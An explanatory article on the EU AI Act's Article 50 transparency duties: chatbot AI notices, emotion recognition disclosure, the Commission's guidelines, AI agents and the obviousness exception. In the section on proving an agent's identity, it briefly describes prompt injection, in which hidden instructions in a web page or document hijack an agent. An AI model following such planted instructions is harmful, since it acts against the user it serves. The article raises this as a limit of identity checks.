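# The EU rule that chatbots must say they are AI

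## What Article 50 says and how it came into effect

The AI Act, officially Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 50 requires companies, public bodies and others to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system or with certain kinds of AI output. It has applied since 2 August 2026. Companies offering a chatbot in the EU must build it so that users learn, by the first exchange at the latest, that they are talking to a machine. The main exception is for cases where this would be obvious to any reasonably attentive person. Article 50 also requires anyone who uses software to infer emotions from faces or voices, or to sort people into groups by their bodily features, to tell the people exposed to it, who may not otherwise notice.

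The Act sorts AI systems into four categories by risk. Article 5 bans some practices outright, including most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, are legal but face the strictest requirements. Article 50 governs the third category, which carries transparency duties. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha, in the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, gives chatbots as an example because they bring a risk of impersonation or deceit. The Act has few requirements for everything else, such as spam filters. The categories overlap, so a system can be high-risk and also fall under Article 50. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published a non-binding interpretation of Article 50. Its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*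 (2026) state that a notice does not legalise a system that Article 5 bans.

### The wording of the two duties

Article 50(1) contains the first duty. In the text that ai-act-law.eu reproduces under *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, it applies to "providers", roughly the makers of a system, and covers AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies or other machines. Providers must ensure that these systems are "designed and developed in such a way" that the people concerned know they are interacting with an AI system, so the provider has to build the notice into the system. Article 50(1) only requires providers to disclose that it is an AI system, not how it works, how reliable it is or what happens to the conversation afterwards.

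The duty has two exceptions. Providers do not have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI if this would be obvious to a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", given the circumstances and the context of use. The duty also does not cover systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crimes, unless the public uses them to report crimes.

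The second duty, in Article 50(3), binds "deployers", those who use a system professionally. It covers two kinds of system, whose definitions appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act. An emotion recognition system is meant to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. A biometric categorisation system uses such data to assign people to categories. A system is exempt from the second definition if the categorisation is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. Biometric data are personal data, such as facial images, that result from technical processing of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics.

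The deployer must disclose the "operation" of the system. According to the European Commission's questions and answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this means disclosing that the system is running, but the deployer need not explain why. The duty applies whether the system analyses people live or from recordings. Article 50(3) also restates deployers' duty to process the personal data in line with EU data protection law.

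The exceptions to the second duty differ from those to the first. Article 50(3) exempts systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, but does not mention prosecution. More important in practice, it has no exception for obvious cases. A shopper may see a camera without knowing that software is guessing their mood, so a visible camera does not relieve the shop of its duty.

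For both duties, Article 50(5) requires the information to reach people in a "clear and distinguishable manner" no later than the first interaction or exposure. The information must also meet applicable accessibility requirements, for instance for people with disabilities. Article 50(6) keeps other law in place, so a deployer who has given the notice may still owe people further information under the Act's high-risk rules or national law.

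The remaining two duties in Article 50 concern content. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect its origin. It exempts, among other things, tools that assist with standard editing. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The provider of a chatbot that generates pictures may therefore have to tell users they are talking to an AI and also put a machine-readable mark in each picture.

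### Providers and deployers

A provider is a person, company, public authority or other body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges money. A software company that offers consumers a chatbot under its own brand is a provider, and so is a city administration that builds its own chatbot and runs it under the city's name.

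A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. For example, a retailer that buys software to estimate the age group and sex of people standing in front of an advertising screen is a deployer, even though it did not write the software and may not understand it. The European Commission interprets authority as taking responsibility for the decision to use the system and for how it is used, which does not require technical control. The employees who switch the screens on are not themselves deployers, because they act under the retailer's instructions.

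The split follows from who can inform the person affected. A chatbot reaches its users through an interface the provider designed, so the provider can put the notice there once for everybody. The maker of emotion recognition software does not know in which shop or call centre its customers will install it, and has no contact with the people whose faces or voices it analyses, so only the deployer can inform them with a sign or an announcement. A business holds both roles if it develops a system and uses it.

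Article 50 applies to the makers of AI systems. It does not expressly cover general-purpose AI models, the trained models that many different products run on. A company that only supplies the model for someone else's chatbot therefore does not have to tell the chatbot's users that they are dealing with an AI, but the Commission encourages such companies to build in features that make it easier for others to do so.

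### Companies outside the EU, and what the Act leaves out

A provider that places its system on the EU market must comply wherever it is based. An American company that offers its chatbot to people in France has the same duty as a French one. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output, even if the provider never placed the system on the EU market. In the Guidelines, the European Commission qualifies this by saying that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use in the EU should not by itself bring a foreign provider under the duty.

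The Act applies a similar test to deployers. It binds those established or located in the EU, and those elsewhere if their system's output is used in the EU. The Commission's examples come from publishing, such as a foreign company that shows a deepfake advertisement to a European audience. The test fits emotion recognition less well. A call centre outside the EU might analyse the voices of callers in Spain and use the results only on its own premises. On a literal reading, the output is then used outside the EU, although the callers are in the EU. Article 2 also lists "affected persons" located in the EU among those to whom the Act applies, which would give an authority some ground for a wider reading.

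Article 2(10) exempts individuals from the obligations of deployers when they use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. For example, someone who uses an emotion-reading app on a friend at dinner does not have to inform the friend under Article 50(3). The exemption does not apply if the person regularly earns money from the activity. It also does not cover providers, so the company behind a companion app must still tell users that they are talking to an AI, even if they use the app privately at home.

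The Act also excludes AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Commission's example is an experiment on whether people can tell a talking AI from a human, which would be pointless if the system had to disclose that it was an AI. Once the researchers use the same system for anything else, they must give the notice. The Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions, so a company cannot use this exemption to try out an undisclosed phone agent on real customers.

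Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, which let anyone freely use, change and pass on the software. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems or any system that falls under Article 5 or Article 50, so an open-source chatbot still needs a notice. A programmer who publishes only a component that is not itself an AI system, such as a model or a software library, has no such duty, but whoever turns the component into a working chatbot and offers it under their own name takes on the duty of a provider.

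### From Article 52 to Article 50

The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act already contained both notice duties, in what was then Article 52. The draft required providers to inform people that they were interacting with an AI system unless this was "obvious from the circumstances and the context of use". It required "users", the draft's word for deployers, to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. It also required disclosure of deepfakes, but did not require providers to mark content.

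The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament both had to agree on the law, and they wanted different changes to the text. According to the chronology in European Sources Online, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and Parliament followed on 14 June 2023. The Council clarified that the exception for obvious cases depends on what would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, a standard from EU consumer law. Parliament wanted the notice to also tell people, where appropriate, which functions used AI, whether a human supervised the system, who was responsible for its decisions and how they could object. It also wanted deployers of emotion recognition and biometric categorisation systems to obtain people's consent before processing their data.

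The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023. They kept the Council's standard and dropped Parliament's longer list and the separate consent requirement. They limited the first duty to systems that interact "directly" with people. In the 2021 draft, the second duty's exception for criminal investigations had covered only biometric categorisation, and the negotiators extended it to emotion recognition. They also added the provider's duty to mark synthetic content and the rule on timing, clarity and accessibility that is now Article 50(5). Parliament and Council signed the Act on 13 June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Article 50 was due to apply two years later.

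The legislators justified the rule in Recital 132, part of the explanatory preamble, on the grounds that AI systems that interact with people or generate content can pose risks of impersonation or deception, whether or not they count as high-risk. The European Commission draws a broader purpose from the same recital: people should be able to make informed decisions about what the system tells them, avoid relying on it too much and adjust their trust accordingly. This is much harder for a notice to achieve, because one sentence may correct a person's false belief about who is talking without changing how much they trust the answers.

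### The Guidelines arrive late

The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 50. The Commission published a first version, *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026), on 8 May 2026 and took comments until 3 June (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission opened consultation on draft guidelines*). The final content appeared on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began.

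The German internet industry association eco called this "a foreseeable false start". In eco's *Transparency Obligations for Artificial Intelligence Commence Amid Regulatory Uncertainty* (2026), its managing director, Alexander Rabe, objected that companies had received the guidelines only 13 days before the deadline, and asked authorities to put guidance before sanctions in the first phase. The complaint about the date is fair, though companies had known the wording of the law for two years and the Commission's draft reading of it for twelve weeks. eco also found it unclear what form a chatbot's notice should take, a choice the Guidelines deliberately leave to providers. The Code of Practice, which the Commission supports as a way to show compliance, covers the marking and labelling of content. Providers of chatbots and deployers of emotion recognition have no equivalent code for their duties.

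The Commission published the Guidelines in July before formally adopting them. The covering act, the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), approved the text but put off adoption until all the translations were ready, and the Guidelines would apply only once adopted. For about three months, then, companies had to comply with Article 50 using guidelines that the Commission had approved but not adopted. Formal adoption reportedly came on 5 November 2026, as document C(2026) 7702, and publication in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, as C/2026/6005. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offers the text in 23 languages and was last updated on 5 November, which is consistent with the reported adoption date.

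The delay had little legal effect because the Guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. However, member states must take the Guidelines into account when they set and apply penalties, which for breaches of Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

### What the AI Omnibus delayed

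While companies waited for the Guidelines, the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before Article 50 began to apply. It postponed the requirements for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which include emotion recognition, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

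The Omnibus delayed only one Article 50 duty, giving providers whose content-generating systems were on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months, until 2 December 2026, to start marking their output. The law firm Morgan Lewis stresses in *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* that the extension did not apply to deployers. It also did not apply to the chatbot notice, so a chatbot that had been online since 2023 needed its notice on 2 August 2026, the same day as a new one.

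None of the Omnibus's 47 recitals explains why the two notice duties kept their date, but the reasons for the other delays suggest an answer. The legislators postponed the high-risk requirements because the technical standards were late and many member states had yet to set up their authorities. They also gave providers of older generative systems time to adapt their practices without disrupting the market. Marking content so that other software can reliably detect it is an engineering problem, and eco complained in July that robust, interoperable standards for it were still lacking. Telling a user "you are chatting with an AI" requires no technical standard. The shortage of authorities affects the notice duties just as much, but the legislators evidently did not think it reason enough to delay them.

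Deployers have had to tell people about emotion recognition systems since August 2026. The high-risk requirements for these systems, which cover matters such as accuracy and human oversight, begin to apply sixteen months after that date.

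## Which AI systems count as interacting directly with people

The first duty in Article 50 applies only to AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons". The Act does not define interaction, but in paragraph 30 of the Guidelines the European Commission divides the phrase into four elements: the product must be an AI system, its provider must intend it to interact, the interaction must be direct, and it must be with a natural person. If any element is missing, the provider does not have to give an AI notice under Article 50(1) and does not need the obviousness exception, under which it must be able to show that people plainly recognise the AI.

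### An AI system

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as content, recommendations or decisions. A customer-service chatbot built on a large language model meets this definition because it infers each reply from what the customer has written. An out-of-office email falls outside the definition because the mail program sends text its owner wrote in advance, without inferring anything. The European Commission also excludes rule-based quick replies, such as when a shop's messaging account answers every message containing "opening hours" with the same timetable.

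The exclusion applies even if some customers believe that an employee typed the timetable, because the Act regulates AI and not automation in general. A harder case is a chatbot that uses a trained model to work out what the customer wants and then sends an answer that an employee wrote in advance. This chatbot should still count as an AI system under Article 3(1), because it infers from the customer's message which answer to send.

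### Intended to interact

For the second element, the European Commission requires that the system be capable of a two-way exchange with a "genuine conversational or responsive character". People can give input by text, voice or physical action, and the system can respond with output that fits the context. A voice assistant meets this test, but a door that checks employees' faces does not, because the Commission regards it as only collecting data. The person doesn't have to start the exchange, so an AI system that sends the first message to get a reply also counts as interacting.

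The Commission added the words about a conversational or responsive character after the consultation. Its May draft, *Bozza linee guida Commissione UE sugli obblighi di trasparenza dellAI Act* (2026), available on an Italian banking-law site, had required only that a two-way exchange be possible. The added words help explain some of the exclusions, such as those for translation tools, transcription tools and software for trying on clothes virtually. A translation tool returns new text that depends on what a person enters, but like the others, it transforms the input rather than answering the person. The Commission does not spell out this reasoning, but it describes the notice as information about the non-human nature of the "interacting counterpart", and few people would regard a translation tool as a counterpart.

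The same idea separates two kinds of programming software. Code completion suggests how the line a programmer is typing might continue, and the European Commission does not count it as interacting directly with people. A coding agent takes an instruction such as "fix the login error", edits several files, runs tests and reports back, perhaps with a question. The Commission includes coding agents if they can interact directly with people. Many products offer both functions, so their providers have to consider a notice for the agent even though code completion needs none. The obviousness exception may cover professional developers who use the agent, but not necessarily an outsider who receives its comments on a shared project.

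An AI search engine's status depends on whether it writes anything. The Commission excludes search and retrieval "without generating or modifying content", so an engine that uses AI only to rank and list web pages falls outside the duty. An engine that composes an answer from those pages does generate content, so the exclusion no longer fits, although the Guidelines contain no example of this kind. If the user can ask a follow-up question, the engine is also hard to distinguish from a chatbot. A short AI-written summary above a list of links is less clear. Its provider could argue that it merely condenses existing text, as a translation tool converts it, but the summary still answers the user's question.

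An AI system can interact with people without using language. The European Commission lists robotic companion pets among interactive AI systems because a person can stroke or call the pet and it responds with movements or sounds. A toy cat that plays one recorded purr whenever a child presses its back is not an AI system. How lifelike the pet looks matters only for the exception that covers obvious interactions with AI.

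### One question and one answer

According to the European Commission, an interaction can consist of a single prompt and a single reply. An AI system on a health insurer's website that answers one typed question about a customer's cover, with no way to continue, is therefore interactive. Including such systems makes sense because a customer who wrongly believes that an employee has confirmed the cover can act on that belief after one answer as easily as after ten.

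However, the Commission's list of systems outside the duty includes "AI-enabled single-turn route-planning tools", an example that was not in the May draft. A route planner also takes one input, a starting point and a destination, and returns one output that depends on it, a route. If the tool is outside the duty because it has only one turn, the example contradicts the general statement.

One way to reconcile them is to read the example narrowly. A planner that returns a line on a map and an arrival time works much like a calculator, and nobody appears to be speaking to the user. On this reading, the planner lacks a conversational or responsive character, and "single-turn" just describes how such tools usually work. But the planner does respond to the user in the ordinary sense of the word. It differs in that no one would mistake its output for a person's, and the obviousness exception is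 meant to settle whether someone would make that mistake. Because the Commission excludes the planner from the definition, the planner's provider does not have to show that the exception applies.

The choice of reading matters for products that resemble both. A travel app might let a user type "a quiet weekend in Porto with two small children" and return a written itinerary with advice, but accept no further questions. Taken literally, the route-planner example would free the app's provider from giving a notice. The general statement about one-time exchanges suggests that a notice is required. It is the better guide because it explains the legal test, while the route planner is one item in a list of examples. A provider would therefore be unwise to remove the follow-up box from a chatbot to try to avoid the duty.

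### Directly

An interaction is direct if the AI system itself communicates with the person, as a chatbot clearly does when it answers customers on a company's website. This usually happens in real time or nearly so, but it can also happen by email, as Thibau Duquin and Frederiek Fernhout of the law firm Stibbe point out in Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*. When a support worker consults an AI tool while writing to a customer, the customer is clearly interacting with the worker, not the tool, even if some of the phrases came from the tool.

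In June 2026 the German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein) asked the Commission about two situations in which both a person and an AI system are involved in replying to a customer. Its consultation response, *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der EU-Kommission in Bezug auf einen Entwurf für Leitlinien* (2026), described a person who only selects from replies that the AI system suggests, and a person who only monitors the system's replies and can step in if necessary. The association found it unclear from the draft guidelines whether the customer was interacting directly with the AI in either situation.

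The European Commission's final Guidelines state that the mere possibility of human intervention or review should not be used to circumvent the duty to disclose. If a supervisor watches twenty chat windows and takes over when a customer gets angry, the earlier messages still count as the chatbot's. The provider does not have to give notice when people send AI-written replies themselves, as long as the replies are "properly reviewed and sent by humans as the main interlocutors".

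A support worker who reads an AI draft, checks it against the customer's problem and sends it meets this condition, even if she changes nothing. A worker who approves every message without reading it does not, because the condition requires a proper review as well as a human sender. Duquin and Fernhout also reject copying and pasting as a way around the duty. They compare the rule with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and does not apply where a human is meaningfully involved. They consider the analogy imperfect because Article 22 concerns who decides the outcome, while Article 50(1) concerns who the person is communicating with.

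How carefully the worker has to read remains unsettled. For AI-written text on matters of public interest, which falls under Article 50(4), the European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. Spell-checking does not count. The Commission has not extended this standard to support chats, where a worker may have only seconds for each message, although an authority could apply it there. A company whose staff approve replies faster than anyone can read them would fail any reasonable standard.

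This is a problem for the provider of the drafting tool, which cannot see how its customers' staff use it. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends on what the provider specifies, including in its instructions and promotional material. A provider therefore has a stronger case that its tool does not interact directly with people if it sells the tool as a drafting aid than if it advertises approving a whole queue of replies with one click.

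Many services mix human and AI messages in the same conversation. The European Commission requires disclosure for each output the AI generates, except those that a human has properly reviewed and sent. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers a customer's first three questions, an employee then takes over and writes unaided, and the chatbot returns in the evening. The customer has to know that the first three answers and the evening ones come from an AI. A general line that the bank "may" use AI would not tell the customer which messages those are, and the law firm Reed Smith considers such wording unlikely to be enough (*Always read the label*, 2026).

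### With natural persons

The natural person does not have to be a consumer. An accountant who uses an AI system at work counts, as does an employee who answers an AI's email on behalf of a company. The European Commission excludes systems that have no direct contact with people, such as assembly robots in a closed factory. It also excludes AI systems that exchange data with each other if nobody is meant to receive the output. Duquin and Fernhout add that the duty still applies if the exchange is part of a longer chain that ends with a person. AI agents often work in such chains.

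### What AI agents must disclose

An AI agent carries out tasks for someone, such as booking a table or answering letters, and may contact other people in the process. The AI Act never uses the word "agent". According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, the Commission considered adding such concepts through the AI Omnibus but decided against it. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) also finds that the Act has no separate legal category for agents, and describes the Guidelines as the first guidance of their kind.

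In paragraph 31 of the Guidelines, the European Commission applies Article 50(1) to agents "capable of interacting" with the people who instruct them or with others they encounter during a task. The May draft used the phrase "designed to interact". The change matters for an agent that a company sells for filling in spreadsheets but that also has access to the user's email, because it can write to strangers even though its provider did not design it to. Duquin and Fernhout note that the new standard goes beyond the literal text of the Act, which covers systems "intended" to interact, though the Commission's own questions and answers still refer to systems "designed" for a two-way exchange. The Slovenian regulator, AKOS, has followed the broader wording. In *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, it tells providers that agents capable of interacting with people are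 interactive AI systems.

Providers have to consider both the people who instruct an agent and the people it contacts. An agent should tell the person instructing it that it is an AI at every new interaction and at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports a result. It must also tell strangers it contacts, who did not choose to use an AI and may have no reason to expect one. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) makes the same distinction. With a chatbot, the person affected is the user, while an agent's email also affects the recipient. The paper would extend transparency to everyone whose rights or interests an agent touches, including a person whose account it modifies through another company's software. This is too broad for Article 50(1), because someone whose account changes in the background has not interacted with the agent.

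A provider often cannot foresee whom its agent will contact. The same product may compare prices for one user and argue with a landlord for another. If the provider cannot reliably determine this in advance, the European Commission wants the provider to design the agent "at the architecture level", and also instruct it, to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The Commission's draft mentioned only the instruction, which the underlying language model may fail to follow. An architectural measure could be a separate component that adds a label to every outgoing email, whatever the model has written.

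The rule applies where an AI system is "reasonably likely" to interact directly with people. *Show your work* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, summarises the rule as covering every situation in which such interaction is possible. That would require far more notices, for example in web forms that software almost always processes without anyone reading them.

### A table, a flat and a removal van

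Suppose Marta is moving to Lisbon and uses a software company's AI agent to book a restaurant, find a flat and arrange the move. The software company, as the provider, is responsible for the notices even though she uses the agent privately. The agent must tell her at the start that it is an AI, unless this is obvious.

The agent first emails the restaurant. The exchange is two-way because an employee reads the message and can reply. It is direct because the agent itself writes and sends the email, and it remains direct even if the reply comes the next morning. It makes no difference that the restaurant is a company, because a person represents it. The European Commission suggests an AI label at the top of such an email as one form of notice. The agent should also state that it is writing for Marta. If Marta had asked only for a draft, read it and sent it from her own account, the restaurant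 would have been dealing with her, and the provider would not have had to notify the restaurant.

The negotiation with the landlord lasts a week and may end in a contract. The landlord must be told no later than the first message that he is bargaining with an AI and, under the Guidelines, that it acts for Marta. When he offers a lower rent for a longer lease, the agent asks Marta for approval and should tell her again that it is an AI. The landlord cannot tell from the notice whether the agent has the power to bind Marta to a lease, which depends on contract law and on what she has authorised.

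To arrange the removal, Marta's agent phones a removal company, and another AI agent answers. If the two systems exchange dates and prices and no person is meant to receive what they say, the call is machine-to-machine contact outside Article 50(1). But neither provider can count on this, because a human may answer when Marta's agent calls, and the removal company's agent takes calls from humans all day. Both agents should therefore disclose that they are AI at the start of the call.

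The call also affects people who are not on the line. For example, the removal company's agent may pass a question from Marta's agent to a human dispatcher. The European Commission includes agents that reach people only through other agents, and Duquin and Fernhout conclude that the duty covers indirect interaction in such cases. This is hard to reconcile with the word "directly" in the Act. Marta, meanwhile, receives a price quoted by an AI. The Commission wants her agent to disclose that it is an AI when it relies on another AI system's output, but does not clearly say whether it must also tell her that the quote came from an AI, which she would want to know before treating the price as firm.

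### Naming the person behind the agent

Article 50(1) requires providers to ensure that people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system" (consolidated wording, reproduced in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*). Neither Article 50(1) nor the draft Guidelines mentioned telling people whom the system acts for. The Commission added this requirement to the final Guidelines in July 2026, reasoning that people need to know where an agent's authority comes from and who is accountable for what it does. Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026) lists it among the key additions. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) calls the result a "decisively agentic reading" of Article 50(1). Reed Smith observes that how much the Commission expects from agents is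 not obvious from the text of the Act.

The Act's history supports the objection that the Commission has gone too far. The negotiators dropped Parliament's proposal that the notice state who was responsible for the system's decisions, and the Commission is now asking for something close to it. EU legislators have also written such rules expressly when they wanted them. Article 8(5) of the Consumer Rights Directive requires a trader who phones a consumer to sell something to say at the start of the call on whose behalf he is calling. Article 50(1) has no such wording, and a court may well hesitate to uphold a fine for breaking a rule that appears only in non-binding guidance.

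The rule can also burden the person using the agent. Marta may not want every landlord she contacts to have her name before she decides to view a flat, perhaps because she fears discrimination. A friend could make the first enquiry for her without giving her name.

The reply to these objections starts from the purpose of the duty. EU courts consider a provision's context and aim as well as its wording, and Article 50(1) aims to reduce the risk of impersonation and deception. Someone who uses a bank's chatbot already knows that the bank is behind it, but a landlord who reads "I am an AI agent" does not know whether he is dealing with a future tenant, a rival landlord or a fraudster. He can hardly make the informed decision that the European Commission expects the notice to allow.

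This is a good reason to have such a rule, but it does not show that Article 50(1) already contains one. A provision's purpose can help a court choose between possible meanings of its words. For example, it supports reading "the natural persons concerned" to include strangers whom an agent contacts, and the wording allows this because the Act does not limit the notice to users. It is much harder to derive a duty to disclose the person behind the agent from a clause that only requires telling people they are interacting with an AI system. Even AKOS, which accepts the Commission's broad view of which agents are covered, does not mention that person when it explains what a notice must contain.

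Many providers will probably comply before the Court of Justice can rule. William Fry's *Part 1* (2026), which discussed the draft, expected national authorities to follow the Guidelines closely and to have to justify any departure. Compliance is also easy for bookings and contracts, because the other side usually needs a name anyway. The dispute is more likely to concern first enquiries, complaints and market research, where people sometimes have good reasons to stay anonymous.

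### Proving an agent's identity

Anyone can program an agent to write that it acts for Marta. The European Commission therefore suggests that agents disclose their identity "to the extent feasible in a verifiable manner". In a footnote, it gives the example of electronic attestations of attributes, which are digital statements whose origin others can check, such as a statement that a person holds a driving licence. These attestations have a legal basis in Regulation (EU) No 910/2014, the EU's law on electronic identification. People could store attestations for their agents in the EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app for official proofs of identity, and companies could use the European Business Wallet, which was still a proposal when the Commission wrote the Guidelines.

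In Marta's case, an issuer whom the landlord trusts might sign an attestation that the agent acts for her and may agree to a rent of up to 1,200 euros. The agent would present it with its first message. The landlord's software would then check the signature and reject the attestation if someone had altered it. The Commission does not require any of this, and the footnote does not explain who would issue attestations for agents. Even with an attestation, the landlord would still have to read or hear that he is dealing with an AI, because the Commission considers markings that people cannot perceive insufficient on their own.

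Without verification, the notice may be useless. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that if an attacker can fake an agent's identity, the people affected cannot tell which system they are dealing with. The paper also warns of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document redirect an agent without a visible sign. A signed credential makes an identity harder to fake but does not prevent prompt injection, and a hijacked agent would still present a valid attestation that it acts for Marta.

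Few agents disclosed or proved their identity in the months before the duty began. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined the public documentation of 30 agents and found that 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Providers of agent platforms for businesses generally left disclosure to their customers. The index did not test the agents' behaviour, so some of the 21 may have disclosed more than their documentation suggested.

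Only seven of the 30 had published stable technical identifiers that websites could use to recognise them, while six used identifiers resembling those of an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its requests to websites. A website can check the signature against a published key to confirm that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature does not show which user the agent is acting for.

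## When no notice is needed: obvious machines and criminal investigations

A provider whose AI system interacts directly with people can leave out the AI notice if those people would plainly recognise that it is AI, or if the law authorises the system for fighting crime. The exception for obvious AI matters to far more companies, and the European Commission narrowed it sharply between its May draft and the final Guidelines.

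### The audience comes first

Under the Act, no notice is needed if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they are dealing with AI, given the circumstances and context of use. In paragraphs 42 to 45 of the Guidelines, the European Commission turns this into a two-step test. The provider first works out which people the system will foreseeably reach, and how well informed and attentive an average member of that audience is. It then asks whether that person would realise that they are dealing with AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act uses the reverse order, mentioning obviousness before the person. Starting with the audience makes it harder for a provider to rely on what its own engineers would notice.

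The audience can be wider than the provider's intended customers. If a company builds a talking guide robot for adult tour groups and a museum lets it roam the entrance hall, the audience also includes the school classes and passers-by who will talk to it. The Commission expects less knowledge and attention from the average audience member if children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely to be present, and more if only professionals have access. Providers should also consider how familiar the audience is with AI, along with social, cultural and linguistic factors.

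The second step depends on what people see and hear. A robot's nature is more obvious when its mechanical parts are visible, as in AKOS's example of a dancing robot, and less obvious when it closely resembles a person or an animal. In a chat or on the phone, a robotic voice supports the provider's case that no notice is needed, while a human-sounding voice or a profile picture of a person weakens it. The Commission adds that people may know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one.

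The provider has to show that the exception applies. In *Is it a bot?*, the law firm Travers Smith advises companies to disclose if in doubt and to document their reasoning if they rely on the exception.

### The average consumer and a box of eggs

The European Commission bases the test on the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. A leading judgment on that standard is the Court of Justice's *Gut Springenheide* (1998). A German company sold eggs under the description "six-grain – 10 fresh eggs" and put a slip in each pack praising the feed's effect on their quality. The six cereals made up only 60% of the feed mix. The local food office told the company to remove both the description and the slip, and the authorities fined its director. A German appeal court found that the packaging was likely to mislead a significant proportion of consumers because it implied that the hens ate only the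 six cereals.

The company objected that the court had not obtained an expert opinion to prove this. Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the Court of Justice whether judges had to establish what real consumers expected, if necessary through a survey, or could work with an objective notion of a purchaser. The Court of Justice answered that judges must consider the presumed expectations of an average consumer who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect, and can generally do so themselves. A national court that finds a case particularly difficult may still commission a poll or an expert report. It then decides under national law what percentage of consumers must be misled to justify a ban.

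By analogy, a judge could decide whether a chatbot is obviously an AI by looking at the chatbot and its setting. A provider could offer user tests as evidence, similar to research experiments on whether people can tell AI from humans. Under this standard, a few confused users should not by themselves rule out the obviousness exception, just as a few careless shoppers do not make an egg box misleading.

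The concept is easier for lawyers than for product designers. In Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act transparency guidelines issued*, the lawyer Nils Rauer called it "familiar but abstract" when commenting on the May draft. He expected smaller companies without in-house lawyers to struggle to turn it into design decisions.

### What the Commission considers obvious

Three of the European Commission's five examples of obvious AI concern people at work. Chatbots that help write or review code need no notice if only professional developers can use them, because developers do not expect to be talking to a human and easily recognise the suggestions as AI output. The same applies to systems that only properly trained health professionals use to support diagnosis and suggest treatments. An internal assistant for questions about personnel, legal matters or IT also needs no notice if the staff have proper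 training and know they are using AI.

A chatbot can easily stop meeting these conditions when people outside its intended audience use it. A coding chatbot that anyone can download also reaches schoolchildren learning to program, and an internal assistant may answer temporary workers who missed the training. AKOS applies the same reasoning to events. A demonstration at a specialist technical conference generally needs no notice if the participants clearly understand that they are talking to an AI, but a demonstration at an event that vulnerable people may attend does need one.

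The other two examples are consumer products. One is AI built into home appliances, as long as it only helps operate the appliance. The other is a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game. The Commission's May draft had exempted AI characters in video games generally, but required a notice for realistic avatars in virtual reality. The Deutscher Anwaltverein objected that these examples overlapped, since a video game can take place in virtual reality and its characters can look like real people. The final version exempts game characters only if the game makes clear that no other person can take part and if the AI is obvious to all users, including vulnerable ones. In an online multiplayer game, a character could be controlled by a person or a program.

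The Commission does require a notice for robotic pets that look and behave much like real animals. The owner's visitors might mistake such a pet for a living cat, even though nobody would mistake it for a human. The Commission also requires a notice for realistic avatars and voices in virtual reality, and for website helpdesks whose replies users may believe a human wrote.

### Is any room left for consumer products?

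In the final Guidelines, the European Commission adds two restrictions that were not in the May draft. It limits the exception to interactions that leave an average member of the audience with "almost no doubt" that they are dealing with an AI. It also states that a provider cannot rely on the exception if the general public, including vulnerable people "for whom the interaction is less obvious", may access the system.

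The first restriction is easy to defend, because an AI is not obvious in any ordinary sense if an average person has to wonder whether a human is answering.

The second restriction is harder to reconcile with the Act. Almost every product on open sale reaches some children and elderly people. The Commission counts vulnerable groups as part of the audience whenever a system is meant for any member of the public, and AKOS makes the same assumption. If the presence of these groups alone ruled out the exception, no consumer product could qualify, and the Act's standard of a reasonably well-informed person would matter only for workplace software.

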